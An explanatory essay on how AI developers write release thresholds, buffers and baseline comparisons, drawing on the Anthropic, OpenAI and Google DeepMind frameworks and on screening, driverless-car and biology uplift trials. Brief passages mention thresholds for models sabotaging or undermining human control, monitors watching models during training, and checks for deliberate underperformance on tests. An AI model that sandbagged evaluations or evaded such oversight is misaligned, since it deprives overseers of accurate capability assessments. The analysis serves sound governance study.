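# Pre-Committed Thresholds and Baseline Comparisons as Constraints on AI Release Decisions

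## What a pre-committed release rule is made of

In a pre-committed release rule, an AI developer states before testing a system which results will lead it to release the system, hold it back, or release it only with extra safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of highly capable models publish such rules in documents called safety frameworks. A safety framework links dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to the safeguards required before release. The developer that writes the rule usually also runs the tests and decides whether to release. Whether the rule still constrains the developer when results are unclear and rivals are releasing depends a good deal on how its parts fit together.

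### The parts of a rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a fairly complete example for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI places a model at the "High" level if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

| Part of the rule | OpenAI's version |
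|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Help that the model gives to people with a basic technical background in creating known threats |
| Test | Automated evaluations, then deeper studies (expert probing, laboratory work) if the reviewers want them |
| Threshold: the level at which a different action follows | "Meaningful" help |
| Baseline: the existing tool, system or person used for comparison | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
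| Margin: how much worse than the baseline a system may be and still pass | No number; any extra help short of "meaningful" |
| Action | Safeguards against misuse before external release, and security controls |
| Judge | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leadership decides, a board committee oversees |
| Power to amend | OpenAI; the Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates |

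The test has two stages. Every model within the framework's scope goes through automated evaluations, and OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold" for each one, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the High level. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can decide that the model has reached that level, that it has not, or that more evidence is needed. OpenAI calls this step "holistic judgment" on everything available. The preset score therefore only informs the decision, which depends on how the group, made up of company leaders, understands the word "meaningful".

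Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board. The officers who apply a threshold can therefore start the process of changing it, including when they might find it inconvenient. A company can also revise its rules when a model is close to a threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model called Astra neared the "Critical" cybersecurity level, the tier above High.

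### Floors, ceilings and what they refer to

A floor is a level that a system must reach, and a ceiling is a level that it must not pass. In AI frameworks, however, a developer may usually go past the ceiling once it has added further safeguards.

Either can be absolute or relative. The pass mark in a driving theory test is absolute because it does not depend on how anyone else scored. If a shop promises never to charge more than 5 percent above the supermarket across the road, that requirement is relative. The supermarket's prices are the baseline, and the 5 percent is the margin. If the supermarket raises its prices, the shop can raise its own and still keep the promise.

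AI developers use both forms, sometimes for the same model. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, which reported on the model's testing when it was released in May 2025, Anthropic set an absolute ceiling on one software test. The model would cross it by solving more than half of 42 programming problems, averaged over ten runs. It solved an average of 16.6, about 40 percent. On a set of four biology tasks, the ceiling was relative, and the model would cross it by matching human performance on all four. It did so on three but fell well short on the fourth, which involved interpreting scientific figures, so it stayed under the ceiling. The same scores would have crossed the ceiling if Anthropic had required a match on only three tasks.

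Testing against a baseline usually requires a comparison group that has only the baseline tools. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how Anthropic did this. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much better people perform with the AI system than with the baseline tools. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains that the company chose the internet as the baseline because it is the most accessible alternative.

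Safety frameworks consist mostly of ceilings on dangerous capability and floors on safeguards. When a model passes a ceiling, the developer has to show that its safeguards reach the required strength, or else wait. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks. All twelve contained safeguards for deployment, and eleven contained measures to protect a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) from theft. The frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia describe safeguards, but METR did not credit them with a stated capability level that would trigger those safeguards. Nine of the twelve gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

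Developers whose frameworks share this outline still differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they test, and how large a buffer they leave between a test result and the threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviewed the fuller frameworks that five large developers had published by July 2026 and found that they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Without these, an outsider may know what the developer worries about but not which result would stop a release, or who would stop it.

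### How the frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. Anthropic sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", each with its own required protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, but removed this commitment in February 2026. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

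Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), the signatories agreed to assess their models' risks, define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable without mitigation, and publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments in 2024.

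Four more companies have since joined the Seoul signatories, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve of the twenty have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still counted twelve in September 2026.

### Why a developer would bind itself

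The case for writing a release rule before testing a model, instead of deciding afterwards, is that having a stake in the result can affect how people interpret it. After months of work on a model, with a launch date near, staff have every reason to find the reassuring interpretation of an unclear result more convincing, and they can do this sincerely.

In an experiment reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file from a lawsuit over a road accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked them to negotiate a settlement. Pairs who learned their roles only after reading the file disagreed less about what a judge would award, and settled more often, than pairs who knew their roles from the start. A release rule that a developer writes before the results arrive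 relies on the same principle, because the developer does not yet know which reading of the evidence will suit it.

The experiment worked because the participants read the file before they had a role. But a developer always knows that it will want to release something, so even if it writes the rule before seeing the results, it can still choose a threshold that it expects to clear.

Anthropic (2026), the post that introduced the third version of the company's policy, gives further reasons for having one. Anthropic wanted an "internal forcing function", a requirement that would make safeguards a condition of launch and so push the company to build them faster. It also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that these would later inform law. Anthropic says the forcing function largely worked. To meet its own standard for biological and chemical risks, it developed classifiers that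 block dangerous requests and answers, and it activated that set of safeguards in May 2025.

### Time inconsistency

Even if the rule is well written and the result is clear, the developer may still prefer to break it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A policy that was best to announce may no longer be best to carry out, even if everyone is rational and the policymaker's aims haven't changed. *Rules Rather than Discretion*, by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), gives the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams or levees. But once houses are standing, protecting them is the better course, and the government pays. People who foresee this build there anyway.

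A safety framework is open to the same problem. A developer that writes one immediately gains trust from customers and officials, attracts recruits who care about safety, and perhaps encourages rivals to show restraint. The burden comes later, if a finished model crosses a ceiling before the safeguards are ready. By then the developer has already received much of the benefit and spent the money on training. Rivals who expect it to release the model anyway have little reason to hold back themselves, which makes it less likely that one company's policy will improve the conduct of others.

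Time inconsistency and self-serving judgement call for different remedies. Fixing a clear threshold early helps prevent a developer from interpreting results in its own favour. It doesn't stop a developer that interprets the result correctly but would still rather release, so someone also has to be able to penalize a breach.

Unlike Kydland and Prescott's government, which learns nothing new between the announcement and the flood, AI developers learn a great deal between one framework and the next, and some old thresholds turn out to be badly chosen. This is a reasonable objection to binding too tightly, and Anthropic defends its 2026 revision partly on these grounds. But a developer that merely finds its rule burdensome can give the public the same explanation as one with a good reason to change it.

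### A condition for the rule to hold

A rough inequality brings these considerations together. It is a simplification: it treats a release as a single decision and expresses everything in money. The rule holds if

G < p × L + R

where G is what the developer gains by releasing now instead of complying first, p is the chance that others recognise the release as a breach, L is the loss that recognition would bring (customers, staff, fines, credibility), and R is the value that the developer itself puts on the harm it avoids by complying.

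Suppose a developer's model has crossed a ceiling and its safeguards need three more months. Releasing today would bring in an extra $200 million. A recognised breach would cost $500 million, the chance of recognition is 30 percent, and the developer values the avoided harm at $80 million. The right-hand side is then 0.3 × $500 million + $80 million = $230 million, so the rule holds by $30 million. The other rows of the table each change one number.

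| Situation | G | p | L | R | p × L + R | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear result, no rival near | 200 | 0.3 | 500 | 80 | 230 | Yes |
| Ambiguous result | 200 | 0.1 | 500 | 80 | 130 | No |
| Rival about to release | 300 | 0.3 | 500 | 80 | 230 | No |
| Rule easy to amend | 200 | 0.3 | 200 | 80 | 140 | No |

*Amounts in millions of dollars; the figures are invented.*

Ambiguity lowers p, because outsiders cannot call something a breach if they cannot tell whether the model crossed the threshold. Pistillo collects criticism of this kind, including that observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's first framework. More precise wording would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic found its own pre-set levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, because its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which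 ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. The company says that it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases, so the rule held even though p was low. This is consistent with a small G, since Anthropic remarked that those safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and presumably with a fairly large R.

Competition raises G and can also lower R. If a rival is about to release a similar model with weaker protection, a developer may conclude that its own delay would prevent little harm. Anthropic now argues similarly that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong mitigations, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This may be right, but every developer can make the same argument at the same time, and R is the only term in the inequality that the developer estimates entirely for itself.

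Easy amendment lowers L. A developer that changes the rule before the release has not technically breached it, and its only loss is the damage to its reputation, which depends on people noticing the change. Zhu compared successive versions of the published frameworks and found that the developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes to their commitments. The share was 30 percent when a vague mention counted as disclosure. Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because language models did the first round of coding and Zhu, who designed the scheme, decided the doubtful cases. Still, the gap between the two figures shows how much the result depends on what is treated as disclosure. In the worked example, once L drops below $120 million, the developer gains by releasing even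 if everyone is certain to recognise the breach, so no improvement in testing would make the rule hold.

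## Thresholds: how the required or forbidden level is written and tested

Some of the ambiguity that can hide a breach comes from how developers write thresholds. A threshold describes what a model could help people do, such as make a weapon, but the developer's tests produce scores. Relating those scores to the threshold takes several steps, each of which requires the developer's judgement.

### From a feared harm to a score

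OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons illustrates the steps. OpenAI first defines the harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It then chooses a scenario in which terrorists without state backing use a known biological threat. The capability that would make this more likely is giving "meaningful" help to novices. To test for this capability, OpenAI examines what the model can tell people about five stages of making such a threat, from the first idea to the release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. Finally, it sets an indicative threshold for each automated test.

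OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that it can measure and that meet certain other conditions. It has none for nuclear weapons, partly because, it says, nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It does have a threshold for chemical weapons, but it gives priority to biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category of biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI might therefore miss the chemical risk from a model that is much stronger in chemistry than in biology.

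Translating a scenario into a capability leaves out everything except the model. The likelihood of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get the materials, and whether the police find them first. A developer can't test any of this before a release, so it makes sense to leave it out. But crossing the threshold then doesn't correspond to any specific increase in the chance of an attack, only to one described as "meaningful".

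The gap between the capability and the test is probably wider. Someone who has read the correct advice about a failed cell culture may still be unable to rescue one. OpenAI calls its automated tests "proxies" and does not require laboratory studies for every model. A test can also understate a model's ability if the testers do too little elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). It still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later achieve.

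The last step is choosing the cut-off score. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous models but also delays more harmless ones. For a blood test, doctors can use a cut-off based on thousands of earlier patients, some of whom turned out to have the disease. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks, so developers have to rely largely on experts' opinions about which scores should worry them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, notes that the framework contains hardly anything about the tests and that readers have to look for them in OpenAI's system cards.

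### The current wording

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has four capability thresholds. In each of its categories, OpenAI has a High level, where a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical level, where it may open an unprecedented one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but less than severe.

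| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | High: "meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" (also covers nuclear and radiological threats). Tracked: the same actors, significant but not severe harm |
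| New biological or chemical weapons | Can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a threat without human intervention | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Critical: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
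| Automated AI research | Can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automation | High: equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Critical: AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates, or a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |
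| Models acting against people's interests | AI systems with wide access could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | No threshold; under research | Tracked: Google DeepMind cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Critical (exploratory): substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale |

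Almost all of these thresholds rest on judgement. Only Anthropic and OpenAI give numbers that could decide a case, and only in the row on AI research. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons also includes figures: a team with millions of dollars, experts numbering in the hundreds, and an event at least as bad as COVID-19. But these describe the scenario and give testers nothing to measure. Google DeepMind's levels contain no measured quantity.

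AI research is easier to put a number on than attacks are, because a developer can watch its own progress but can't observe attacks that haven't happened. Google DeepMind says it may consider how much its own research has sped up, in addition to test results, when it assesses these levels. Such evidence can arrive late. OpenAI calls its one-fifth criterion a "lagging indicator", and the faster pace must last for several months before it counts, by which time the acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch is well under way.

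Even a numerical threshold can leave a lot to interpretation. Anthropic uses an example to explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic compares the actual rate with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and with the rate it would expect without that help, which nobody can observe. It must also be plausible that automation, and not extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling.

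Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, but AI tools have kept it steady. AI has then doubled the pace of progress relative to what it would have been. Under Anthropic's July 2026 clarification, this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. The distinction is sensible, but few readers would have guessed it from the February wording, which referred to a model that Anthropic judged "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

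### Early warnings and buffers

Developers need tests that give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level, because a model can improve a good deal between one test and the next. Users may also find ways to get more capability out of a model after its release, and safeguards can take months to build.

Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These thresholds may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind investigates how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response, which usually means applying safeguards. If the company concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold as part of its response. This is reasonable when the threshold was set too low, but it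 means that the company, though obliged to investigate and respond to an alert, can decide that the alert was false and move the threshold.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic also committed to retesting after each fourfold increase in effective compute, or after a set number of months if that came sooner.

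The buffer has to be larger than the growth in effective compute between tests multiplied by any gains that come afterwards. Suppose a model with effective compute C scores just below the warning level. With a sixfold buffer, the danger should begin no earlier than 6C. The next test, at 4C, sets off the alarm with a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 remaining. If users later find tools that help the model as much as doubling its effective compute would, the model at 4C performs like one at 8C, which is past the dangerous level.

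To know whether a test provides a sixfold buffer, a developer has to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would perform. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Weak elicitation reduces the buffer because the model is closer to the dangerous level of capability than its score suggests. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

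The second version of the policy dropped the figure and instead required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance, and testing that matched the effort Anthropic expected from attackers. There was a good argument for removing the buffer, because one that nobody can verify gives false reassurance. But the replacement doesn't state how far from the threshold a model must be. Google DeepMind's "safety buffer" has no stated size either.

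### From fixed tests to an affirmative case

Anthropic also stopped specifying the tests in advance in October 2024. Its first policy had relied on prespecified evaluations approved by the board. Later versions required an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, and staff would gather all the available evidence in a report for the decision-makers. As written, this standard is demanding because the company has to show that the model is safe enough, not just that there is no evidence of danger.

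Anthropic said it made the change because tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be triggered well below the level that mattered. It also said the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Anthropic's experience gives these reasons some support. Its first policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A year later Anthropic no longer believed that this ability, at the level it had first considered, called for those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further tests and faster preparation. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test with ones it considered better, and it acknowledged that, on one reading of the old policy, it should have amended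 the text first.

The drawback of an affirmative case is that outsiders can no longer check a result against a stated number. Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 60 percent on a named test, and a model scores 63. Anyone can see that the safeguards are due. Under an affirmative case, the company could argue that the model is still far from the threshold because the questions were too easy or because it did badly on a harder task. The company may well be right, but outsiders who disagree can't point to a breach and can only offer a different opinion.

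In the review it published alongside the new policy, Anthropic reported, among other lapses, that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests, but the company could identify it because the policy gave the interval as a number. It would be much harder to establish that a model was slightly less than "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

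System cards still include numerical cut-offs, such as the programming limit for Claude Opus 4. But because a card gives the cut-off together with the result, readers can't tell from the card alone which came first, unless an earlier card used the same cut-off. OpenAI uses indicative thresholds, which inform the decision without settling it. As a compromise, a developer could publish thresholds of this kind before testing. It could still override them, but outsiders would know when it had done so and could ask for an explanation.

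Anthropic has since moved further from fixed tests. In its current policy, it states that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies on "strong" arguments for safety, and admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. Without third parties, the developer both makes the argument and judges its strength, and this weakness became more serious as the evidence grew less clear. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had passed its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

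### Floors on safeguards

If a developer may pass a ceiling once it has added safeguards, the ceiling is only as strict as the standard for those safeguards. The simplest standard is a list of required controls. Outsiders can check a list fairly easily, but it can go out of date, and a company can install every item and still be poorly protected. Anthropic replaced much of its list with required outcomes in October 2024, and now considers lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". When it made the change, it also published a plan, which it described as non-binding, with four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the filters.

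OpenAI also states its floor as an outcome, requiring safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its staff identify how the harm could happen, choose safeguards against each route, and decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result it must achieve. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the protection inadequate. Each safeguard can therefore have a numerical threshold, but OpenAI sets it for the particular release, and the general standard has no number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for not specifying a level of assurance and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

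A single number would not be enough, because safeguards work in combination. For example, if a hypothetical filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, of getting at least one answer. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10 percent with the same filter. One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but a developer that promised only a 99 percent blocking rate would have left out account closure, which made most of the difference in this example.

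Another approach is to specify the attackers that the safeguards must stop. Google DeepMind does this for the theft of model weights, using security levels from RAND, a research organisation. Higher levels are meant to stop more capable attackers. For its misuse thresholds, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", with added measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. For AI research, it recommends level 3 or 4, depending on the threshold. These levels refer to RAND's goals, not the specific measures RAND lists, and Google DeepMind can decide that a different level is adequate. For protection against misuse after release, it requires a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable) once a model reaches a critical level. An internal body decides whether to accept the safety case.

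Which attackers a security standard covers can matter as much as the level of protection it requires. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic widened an exclusion in the security standard for its third safety level. The exclusion had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now covers sophisticated insiders in general.

Anthropic now also uses its own earlier safeguards as a floor. For known biological and chemical weapons, it promises filters "at least as robust as" its first ones, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. This guards against quiet weakening, but a filter of the same quality may stop fewer attackers a year later because attackers learn. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong, applied to more uses. Its recommendation for the whole industry at that threshold is much more demanding and would probably require security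 near RAND's level 4, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting it on its own.

A developer may also reach a threshold before it has written the safeguard standard that applies there. In 2025, OpenAI had no safeguard standard for Critical models. Its framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused the work on Astra that did not meet them, while other work continued. It had not yet revised the framework.

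Some of the requirements OpenAI introduced that summer are more exact than anything in the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch models during training and testing. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors surfacing concerning activity. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor with access to the logs could check whether staff did so.

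## Baselines: how a system is compared with one that already exists

Developers often can't say which test score would make a model too dangerous to release. They can avoid part of that problem by comparing the model with something people already accept. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach to organisations that want AI to take over an existing process. The correct answers needed to score either system may be unknown or take years to emerge, but the organisation can still measure how the two differ. The conclusion it can draw depends on the baseline and on whether the new system has to be better or only not much worse.

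### Better, or not much worse

A superiority test requires evidence that the new system is better than the baseline, while a non-inferiority test requires evidence that it is not worse by more than the margin, M. Both use a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Let L be the lower limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the new system's score minus the baseline's, where higher scores are better.

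Superiority: L > 0

Non-inferiority: L > −M

Suppose a new model scores 1 point higher than the old one, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 3.5, and the margin is 2 points. The model passes the non-inferiority test because −1.5 is above −2, but it fails the superiority test because −1.5 is below zero. If a smaller sample had given an interval from −6 to 8, the model would have failed both. When the result measures a harm, such as the rate of missed cancers, lower is better, so the upper limit has to be below zero for superiority or below the margin for non-inferiority. If the harm is compared as a ratio, these thresholds become 1 and 1 plus the margin.

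A large Swedish trial of breast screening shows how much can depend on the margin. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read them and helped the radiologists detect cancers. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The protocol set a margin of 20 percent.

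The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20, but it would have failed with a margin of 15 percent. It did not show superiority because the confidence interval includes 1. The data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18 percent, which would mean roughly one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

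Accepting that possibility makes sense if the new system has other advantages. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports that AI cut radiologists' reading workload in this trial by 44 percent. Screening with AI also caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. The margin is in effect how much worse a result the trial's designers were willing to accept in exchange for such benefits. An AI developer that sets its own margin has a reason to choose a wide one.

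An interim analysis may show only that a system is non-inferior to the existing one, while the full trial shows that it is superior. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers reported only that detection had not declined. In the full trial the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, and the confidence interval for their ratio was 1.09 to 1.51, which showed superiority on this outcome.

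### A previous model or a human expert

The developer's own previous model is usually the easiest baseline to test against. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes two ways for a new model to pass this comparison. It can be less capable than a model the developer already considers safe without safeguards. Or it can be about as capable as a model that needs safeguards, if the developer gives the new model similar ones.

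Comparing a new model with an existing one works well when the new model is a smaller, cheaper version of the old one. It works less well when the new model can do something the old tests never covered. A model that can guide someone through laboratory work using images might score lower than its predecessor on written biology questions and still be more dangerous. The developer also has to prompt both models the same way and check that a low score isn't caused by refusals or deliberate underperformance. If a new model improves modestly on its predecessor, the Forum accepts the gain without deeper testing only if the model still seems far from the threshold.

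Human experts provide a baseline that is easier to interpret. If a novice with the model's help still performs far below an expert on a key task, the developer can argue that lack of expertise remains an obstacle to an attack. This argument assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. It also depends on who counts as an expert, how much time they have, what they may look up, and whether they have an incentive to do well. Hurried, unpaid experts will score lower than motivated ones, which will make the model look more capable. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators need to make human baselines more rigorous and report them more openly, and they offer a checklist.

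### Driverless cars and human drivers

In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, wanted to compare its cars with a benchmark that reflected a "nominal safe driver". It declined to rely on comparisons with people driving at their worst, because a driverless car would pass too easily. A crash rate for all drivers is also an easier standard than the one Waymo wanted, because it includes people who are drunk or exhausted.

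To compare driverless cars fairly with human drivers, researchers start with police records of human crashes and correct for the types of vehicle and road. They also add an estimate of the crashes that people never report, because driverless companies must report even minor ones. For example, if police records contain 3 crashes per million miles and a driverless company reports 2.5, the company's rate is 17 percent lower. But if the researchers estimate that people fail to report two crashes in five, the human rate rises to 5 and the company's rate is 50 percent lower.

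Using corrections of this kind, Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million miles of Waymo's driverless travel with human benchmarks in 2024. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts, they found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury. Insurance claims offer a way to avoid some of the problems with police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in four cities:

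| Human baseline | Reduction in property-damage claims | Reduction in bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88 percent | 92 percent |
| Drivers of the newest cars, with modern driver assistance | 86 percent | 90 percent |

The choice between these baselines hardly affected Waymo's result because its advantage was so large, but it would matter for a weaker system. Based on the rounded figures, drivers of the newest cars had about 14 percent fewer property-damage claims than drivers in general, so a system with 10 percent fewer claims than drivers in general would still have had more than drivers of the newest cars.

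One company's results also don't represent the whole industry. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used drivers for Uber and other ride-hailing services in San Francisco as its baseline. During its driverless pilot, Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles than the human drivers, while Cruise, then its main rival, had significantly more. Both records were short, at about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise.

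### Novices with only a web search

For dangerous capabilities, the human baseline is often what people can do without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the web, but with all known AI tools blocked, including AI summaries on search pages. The other could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

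The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial, and it did not show that AI helped. It also did not rule out meaningful help, because the interval includes an increase of more than two and a half times. To show that a model is below a ceiling, a developer needs the upper limit of the interval to fall below the largest uplift it would accept. If that had been a 1.5-fold increase in success, the trial could not have shown that the model was below it. A superiority test puts the burden of proof on people who think the model is dangerous, so a small, noisy study will usually clear the model.

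This trial was too small for its main outcome, largely because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, ruling out a 1.5-fold increase from a success rate of 6 percent would take about 1,500 people in each group. Even a trial of that size would fail to rule out the increase one time in five if the model gave no help.

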